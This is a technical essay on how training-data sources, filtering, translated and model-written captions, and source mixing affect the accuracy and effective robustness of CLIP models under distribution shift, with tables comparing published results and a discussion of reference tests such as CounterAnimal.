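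Later work has mostly refined these ideas. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) combines the scores of several filters. The method needs good filters to start from, so the paper rebuilds a data filtering network from public data. When the network was trained on CC-12M, the data it selected gave 29.7% accuracy on ImageNet at the medium scale. Fine-tuning the network on ImageNet and the two captioning datasets raised this to 34.2%, and fine-tuning on ImageNet alone raised it to 33.3%. More fine-tuning did not help, as 400,000 examples gave 34.2% and 3 million gave 33.5%.

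### Translated captions

CLIP filters also discard much of the non-English web. OpenAI's CLIP scores English captions higher, and Gadre and colleagues found that the share of English grows as the filter becomes stricter. The filter may therefore discard a good photograph from a Turkish or Japanese page only because its caption isn't in English.

In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024), Nguyen et al. translated non-English captions into English before filtering. They compared training on a filtered set of original captions with training on that set plus a filtered set of translated captions. With 128 million training pairs seen in both cases, the combination raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.6% to 33.6% and the shift average from 26.0% to 28.0%.

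These gains are equal, but they are best read as movement along the trend, perhaps with a small step above it. If the trend has the same slope as for the unfiltered DataComp models, two more points on ImageNet would bring the shift average to about 27.7%. The observed average is only 0.3 points higher, a difference as large as the scatter among the random subsets.

Telling the two apart would require a fitted trend line for each dataset. It would also require separate results for each shift, because translated data might help with ObjectNet's household objects but not with sketches. Another comparison should add the same number of extra English pairs, which a less strict filter would supply. The combined set has more distinct pairs than the original, so the model repeats each pair less often, and the five-source runs show how much that alone can contribute.

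*Meta CLIP 2* (Chuang and colleagues, 2025) extended MetaCLIP's balancing to untranslated captions from all over the world. Earlier multilingual CLIP models had been worse in English than models trained on English alone. Chuang and colleagues found the same with a large vision transformer, but the next size up scored 0.8 points higher on ImageNet with worldwide data than with English data. They had also lengthened training so that the model saw as many English pairs as before. This fits the idea that sources compete for a network's limited capacity, but the result only concerns ImageNet accuracy, so it doesn't show that a larger network would avoid dilution.

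### Captions written by models

Instead of discarding a pair with a bad caption, one can give the image a new caption. Nguyen tried this in *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023), which mixes web captions with captions from a model. *HQ-CLIP* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that paper's results alongside those of DataComp's best filter. At the medium scale, the mixture scored higher on ImageNet (31.0% against 29.7%) and on the average of 38 tests (37.6% against 32.8%). With ten times as much data, it scored lower on ImageNet (59.8% against 63.1%) but still higher on average (55.1% against 53.7%).

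Both projects found that training only on generated captions was worse than mixing them with the originals. Wei and colleagues think generated captions are too similar to each other. Their method gives a vision-language model both the picture and its web caption and prompts it to write a better description. The web caption helps because it can contain facts that the picture doesn't show. Without it, ImageNet accuracy at the medium scale fell from 40.2% to 39.1%.

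Wei and colleagues report each shift separately, which allows a better test than the average over six shifts. They trained plain CLIP at two scales on pairs chosen by Fang and colleagues' filter. The predictions below come from extending the probit line through those two models to the ImageNet accuracy of HQ-CLIP, which was trained on both web captions and rewritten ones.

| Test | Plain CLIP, medium scale | Plain CLIP, large scale | Line's prediction at 70.6% on ImageNet | HQ-CLIP, large scale |
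|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 37.6% | 68.7% | – | 70.6% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 30.7% | 60.0% | 62.0% | 63.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 43.0% | 75.4% | 77.2% | 80.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.2% | 54.9% | 56.8% | 57.3% |
| ObjectNet | 25.0% | 55.0% | 57.1% | 60.6% |

HQ-CLIP is above the line on all four tests, by as much as 3.5 points on ObjectNet. The medium-scale version is also above it on all four, by about 0.4 to 1.9 points. These results are better evidence for a higher trend than those from any of the filters, and they come from training on the same pictures with additional text.

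HQ-CLIP's gain can't be credited to its rewritten captions alone, because it also adds two terms to the training loss: one for recognising short tags and one for rejecting subtly wrong descriptions. At the medium scale, standard training on rewritten captions gave 40.2% on ImageNet and a six-shift average of 32.7%. That average is about a point higher than the plain models' line predicts, so the captions probably account for part of the gain. At the large scale, the six-shift average understates the change, because accuracy fell by more than ten points on ImageNet-O but improved on every other shift.

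The rewritten captions also bring in knowledge from outside the dataset. Wei and colleagues generated them with Qwen2-VL, an open model that they had fine-tuned on 10,000 captions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A model trained on many drawings can name the object in a sketch whose web caption gives only the artist or a file number. This makes the sketch a useful training example without adding any images to the dataset. If this is how the method works, its effect is close to that of Theorem 3, except that the more capable model writes captions instead of choosing pairs.

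### From avoiding mixtures to designing them

Nguyen, who led the six-source study, has since argued for more diversity in training data. In a 2026 dissertation, Nguyen presents the dilution result as showing that "indiscriminately mixing" web sources undermines generalisation, and concludes that quality comes first. In the next chapter, Nguyen criticises the filters that researchers built on that lesson, having found that they tend to overfit to existing benchmarks and leave out valuable data, such as pages in other languages. Nguyen concludes that diversity should be "a deliberate design decision" rather than a by-product of collecting data.

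The two positions are compatible. The first is about drawing pairs at random from the available sources, and the second is about taking a particular kind of data that a filter had wrongly excluded, making it usable, and adding it back. DataComp's results support the complaint about benchmarks, since models trained on data from filters designed to target ImageNet gained less on the shifted tests than their ImageNet accuracy predicts.

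But the dissertation's account of dilution goes further than the experiments, which did not show that mixing lowers accuracy. In Gadre and colleagues' medium-scale runs, mixing raised accuracy a great deal. The argument against careless mixing also relies on trend lines, while the argument for deliberate diversity relies mostly on plain accuracy. Fitting trend lines to the translated and recaptioned datasets would allow both arguments to be judged by the same measure.

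## Do the results hold at larger scale and with other measures?

The six-source study used 5 to 15 million pairs per source, at most 30 million in a mixture, and one type of image encoder, a ResNet-50. OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs and others have since trained on billions, so the results might hold only for small models. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and attribute it to the computation required. They cite OpenAI's report that training a single model on 400 million pairs took 18 days on 592 GPUs, and comparing trends requires several models for every source and mixture.

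### Would the trends stay where they are?

Nguyen and colleagues still expect larger models to behave the same way. They point out that OpenAI's models improve steadily with compute and follow linear trends under natural distribution shifts. But OpenAI trained all of these models on the same private dataset, so this evidence only shows that the trends hold for one training distribution as models grow.

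They also cite a remark by OpenCLIP's developers that OpenCLIP models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same effective robustness trend as OpenAI's models. This can't be true of every source on every shift, because the YFCC and LAION lines are far apart on ImageNet-R and can't both match OpenAI's. The remark is more plausible for ImageNet-V2, where all six sources share one trend.

Nguyen and colleagues' remaining argument relies on Miller and colleagues' finding that models trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10 stayed on the same line, even with 1% of the data. Nguyen and colleagues note that 5 to 15 million pairs is a similar fraction of OpenAI's 400 million. The fractions are similar, but the CIFAR-10 experiments compared 500 images with tens of thousands, far fewer than the millions and hundreds of millions of pairs used for CLIP.

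None of this evidence comes from mixtures, but it bears on them indirectly. A pool that is half YFCC and half LAION is also a distribution, and a smaller pool with the same proportions is a random subset of it. If every distribution keeps the same line at any scale, the mixture does too, and its line stays between those of its sources. Nguyen and colleagues checked this directly only by comparing mixtures of 15 and 30 million pairs, which agreed closely.

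The indirect argument could fail in several ways. Lines with different slopes can cross at accuracies beyond those tested. A larger network might have enough capacity to keep what it learns from each source separate. The argument also assumes fixed mixing proportions, which become hard to maintain when the smaller source runs out. RedCaps has about 12 million pairs, so in an equal mixture of 400 million, each RedCaps pair would appear about 17 times in every pass. The experiment would then test the effect of repetition as well as mixing.

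### Large datasets compared one at a time

Cherti's team trained CLIP models on up to 2.3 billion LAION pairs and compared them with OpenAI's models of the same architectures. For each dataset, they fitted a power law, E = βC^α, to the error E of the best models at different levels of training compute C. The table gives the fitted exponents and the corresponding change in error when compute increases tenfold.

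| Test | Exponent, LAION | Exponent, OpenAI's data | Error removed by 10× compute, LAION | Error removed by 10× compute, OpenAI's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.11 | −0.16 | 22% | 31% |
| Shifted versions of ImageNet, average | −0.13 | −0.24 | 26% | 42% |
| Retrieval, MS-COCO | −0.08 | −0.05 | 17% | 11% |
| Retrieval, Flickr30K | −0.19 | −0.10 | 35% | 21% |

The first two rows also show how the trends differ. If error on both tests is a power of compute, we can eliminate compute and get

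$$E_{\text{shifted}} \propto E_{\text{reference}}^{\;\alpha_{\text{shifted}}/\alpha_{\text{reference}}}$$

The exponent is about 1.2 for LAION and 1.5 for OpenAI's data. When a model's ImageNet error falls by 10%, its error on the shifted tests falls by about 12% with LAION and 15% with OpenAI's data. So the source still affects the trend at this scale, and the gap between two sources can change as models improve. The evidence for OpenAI's data is thin because the fit used only three models. The average also includes ImageNet-A, where the usually linear trend curves.

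Even with billions of pairs, which source is better depends on the test. With the same large image encoder, OpenAI's model and one trained on LAION score almost the same on ImageNet, at 75.5% and 75.2%. The LAION model does better at retrieval on MS-COCO, where the right image is among its top five results 71.1% of the time, against 61.1% for OpenAI's.

Cherti's team also found that a larger dataset doesn't always help. Their two smaller encoders did no better with 2 billion pairs than with 400 million when training covered 3 or 13 billion samples, counting repeats. The larger dataset brought a clear improvement only when training covered 34 billion samples. In Gadre and colleagues' DataComp runs, a mixture probably gained much of its accuracy by repeating each pair less often. So someone who already has a large enough single source may gain little from adding a second one, which would still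 dilute the first.

*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) compares datasets in much more detail. The team trained models of 15 sizes on between 1.28 million and 3.07 billion samples, using three datasets of about 1.4 billion pairs each: DataComp's best filtered set, Re-LAION (a safety-cleaned version of LAION), and the still-downloadable part of DFN-2B, the set chosen by Fang and colleagues' data filtering network.

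ImageNet accuracy rose faster with DataComp than with Re-LAION, while retrieval performance was about equal. DFN outperformed both datasets on each task, but Nezhurina and colleagues trained on it for only 300 million samples, so its lead at larger scales is an extrapolation.

These fits give some reason to trust small experiments. Nezhurina and colleagues used runs of up to 3 billion samples to predict that a large CLIP model trained on 12.8 billion samples from DataComp would reach 79.6% on ImageNet, with a 95% interval of 78.8% to 80.4%. Gadre and colleagues had measured 79.2%.

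They also found that MaMMUT, which adds caption writing to CLIP's training, did worse than CLIP at low compute but overtook it between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations, counting one forward pass per sample). If each pair takes about 20 GFLOPs, the largest single-source runs by Nguyen and colleagues used only about 5 × 10⁹ GFLOPs by the same count. The MaMMUT comparison was between training methods rather than datasets, but it shows that a ranking found at this scale may not hold at a larger one.

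The shared trend that Nguyen and colleagues found on ImageNet-V2 seems to hold roughly, but not exactly, among large datasets. This is a rough check based on results that Nezhurina and colleagues collected for published models. OpenAI's model and the LAION model differ by 0.3 points on ImageNet, but OpenAI's is 2.1 points ahead on ImageNet-V2. Models trained on MetaCLIP's data and on DataComp both score 79.2% on ImageNet and differ by 0.6 points on ImageNet-V2. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images, so sampling error is about half a point per model.

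This study provides little evidence about how sources affect performance on the harder shifts. Nezhurina and colleagues fitted curves for the average over five shifted tests, but only for models trained on DataComp. Their three datasets also all come from Common Crawl, so they mainly compare ways of filtering it, whereas Flickr and Reddit differ in what people post.

### The mixing test at hundreds of millions of pairs

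Neither of these large studies trained on mixtures of sources. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full mixing test at hundreds of millions of pairs, which requires training enough models on each source alone and on the mixture to fit trends.

Gadre and colleagues' medium-scale mixtures, which also showed dilution, come closest to a larger-scale test. But the largest of them had only about twice as many distinct pairs as Nguyen and colleagues' largest. Each model also trained on 128 million samples in total, fewer than the roughly 240 million in 16 passes through 15 million pairs.

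A larger test would need at least two sources with hundreds of millions of pairs each. RedCaps and WIT are much too small, and even the full Flickr collection from which OpenAI drew its YFCC subset has only about 100 million items. Researchers could instead compare two large parts of Common Crawl, such as shopping sites and news sites, but that would be a different experiment from mixing Flickr with Reddit.

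The compute needed could be less than it looks. CLIP training normally lowers the learning rate on a schedule set by the planned length of the run, so each length needs its own run. Nezhurina and colleagues also tried a constant learning rate, which lets one run supply measurements at many lengths, and found that CLIP and MaMMUT ranked in the same order. They put the saving at 98%, but based on their GPU hours for DataComp (372,000 against about a million), it seems to be just under two thirds. Either saving would make it easier to fit a trend for each source and mixture.

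### A second reference test

Effective robustness also depends on the reference test, and changing that test can reverse a comparison between models. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) plotted ImageNet-V2 accuracy for models trained on ImageNet and for CLIP models trained on YFCC. The YFCC models mostly had the higher line when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models had the higher line when the reference was a test set drawn from YFCC.

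Models tend to do worse on a reference test that differs from their training data. The baseline then predicts low accuracy on the shifted test, so the model can beat that prediction without being especially good at handling the shift. Nguyen and colleagues used ImageNet as their only reference test, and none of their six training sources is ImageNet.

Shi and colleagues propose using one reference test for each training dataset. To make one from YFCC, they kept images whose tags match exactly one ImageNet class name and set aside 50 for each class that had enough, which gave 22,550 images in 451 classes. For LAION, they matched the captions instead and got 20,400 images in 408 classes. They then predicted shifted accuracy from both reference accuracies, x₁ on ImageNet and x₂ on the new test:

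$$\text{logit}(\text{predicted shifted accuracy}) = w_1\,\text{logit}(x_1) + w_2\,\text{logit}(x_2) + b, \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

This makes the baseline a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness becomes the distance above it in percentage points. Shi and colleagues fitted one plane to 103 models trained on ImageNet, YFCC or both, and another to 107 models trained on ImageNet, LAION or both. The table shows effective robustness averaged over the four shifts from the six-source study. Some values are negative even with one reference because the baseline is fitted to all the models, not just those trained on ImageNet.

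| Comparison | Training data | One reference | Two references |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| | Both | 0.73 | −0.03 |
| | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| | Both | 3.32 | 0.16 |
| | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

CLIP's advantage nearly vanishes with two references, and the predictions become far more accurate. For the LAION comparison on ImageNet-R, r² rises from 0.22 with one reference to 0.98 with two. An extra term always improves a fit a little, but one more coefficient for 107 models can't explain a jump this large.

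The plane also does fairly well on larger models that Shi and colleagues left out of the fit. OpenCLIP models trained on 400 million LAION pairs are 39.8 points above the one-reference baseline on ImageNet-R and 38.9 above it on ImageNet-Sketch. With two references, the gaps are 7.5 and −1.3 points. So a plane fitted mostly to small models explains most of the lead of models trained on over 25 times as many LAION pairs, though 7.5 points is still a sizeable error.

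### Would LAION still beat YFCC?

Shi and colleagues compared YFCC and LAION separately with ImageNet, but not with each other. Both are about level with ImageNet when two references are used, so the large gap between YFCC and LAION on ImageNet-R would probably shrink a great deal, and small differences could determine which ranks higher.

That wouldn't make YFCC as useful as LAION for recognising drawings. About a quarter of the LAION images that Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled by hand were renditions, so a test set drawn from LAION probably contains many. Accuracy on that test then partly measures how well a model recognises drawings, and controlling for that accuracy removes the strength that makes LAION useful on ImageNet-R.

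Shi and colleagues assume that the reference tests are much closer to each other than to the shifted test. The assumption is reasonable for ImageNet and YFCC, both mostly photographs, but doubtful for ImageNet and LAION when the shifted test consists of drawings. They also acknowledge that the usual shifted tests may differ less from web training data than from the data used to train ordinary classifiers.

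Which measure to use depends on the question. Someone choosing training data for a model that must handle drawings should care about LAION's advantage at a given ImageNet accuracy, whatever its cause. But to judge whether CLIP can handle kinds of images it has hardly seen, one should use both references, and the answer is then much less favourable to CLIP. Consistent with this, CLIP lost most of its advantage on renditions when Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed them from LAION.

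Improvements can still show up under the new measure. SLIP, which adds learning from altered copies of images to CLIP's training, kept an average advantage of 3.2 points when trained on YFCC. Shi and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion from this, because the altered copies may amount to a different training distribution.

### Where a mixture would fall

The models trained on combined data are a further test of dilution, by a mostly different group of researchers. With one reference, the average effective robustness of models trained on mixtures is between that of models trained on the two sources on all four shifts, both for ImageNet with YFCC and for ImageNet with LAION. The same is true for mixtures of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 on three tests that resemble CIFAR-10. These averages combine models with different accuracies and mixing proportions, so they are weaker evidence than separate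 trend lines, but the result is the same in all eleven comparisons.

With two references, there is little robustness left to dilute, and this order disappears. In the eight comparisons on ImageNet's shifts, the mixtures fall between their sources twice, above both four times and below both twice, never more than about two points outside the sources' range.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose all the models lie exactly on one plane with w₂ = 0.8 and b = −0.5, and all have 50% accuracy on ImageNet, which is a logit of zero.

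| Invented training data | ImageNet | Test drawn from source A | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 50% | 70% | 54% |
| Mixture of A and B | 50% | 60% | 46% |
| Source B | 50% | 40% | 30% |

With ImageNet as the only reference, the mixture has less effective robustness than A and more than B. With both references, none of the three models has any effective robustness. The choice of reference doesn't change each model's accuracy on the shifted test, so the disadvantage of mixing remains. The second reference explains this disadvantage, because a model trained partly on B is worse at the kind of image that A supplies.

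Extending this to all six sources would require a reference test for each one and a baseline with six accuracies. Shi and colleagues say their method should generalise, but that fitting it could need many more models. It would also be hard to build tests from some sources. For example, Wikipedia captions often name a person or a place, so relatively few may contain the name of an ImageNet class.

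### A test aimed at CLIP's own mistakes

Even with a different reference, the comparison may still be biased, because researchers designed many of the shifted tests with ImageNet models in mind. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) make this criticism in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* and offer CounterAnimal, a test built around CLIP's weaknesses. It uses real photographs of animals and compares a model's accuracy on common backgrounds, such as snow for polar bears, with its accuracy on unusual ones, such as grass. A model that has learned to rely on the snow will do worse on the second group.

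The project page for *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* reports notable performance drops for CLIP models trained on LAION or OpenAI's data. Models trained on ImageNet were more robust, the opposite of the usual result. Wang and colleagues find the weakness across different encoders and training datasets, though they report that larger models and higher-quality data reduce it.

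The reversal between CLIP and ImageNet models should be interpreted with caution, because a test aimed at CLIP can make ImageNet models look better than they are, just as a test made from the mistakes of ImageNet models can for CLIP. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), which uses CounterAnimal among other background tests, also argues that reliance on backgrounds can't be the only cause of CLIP's drops. For example, the photographs with unusual backgrounds could also be harder in other ways.

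The first problem has less effect on comparisons between CLIP models trained on different data, though a test built from one model's mistakes may still be hardest for models with similar training data. The weakness appears with more than one source, which matters for mixing. If LAION and another source both show polar bears almost only on snow, a mixture of the two will as well, and the effective robustness of a model trained on it should again fall between those of models trained on each source alone. A source with enough animals in unusual places would help, but testing on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch can't show which source that is.
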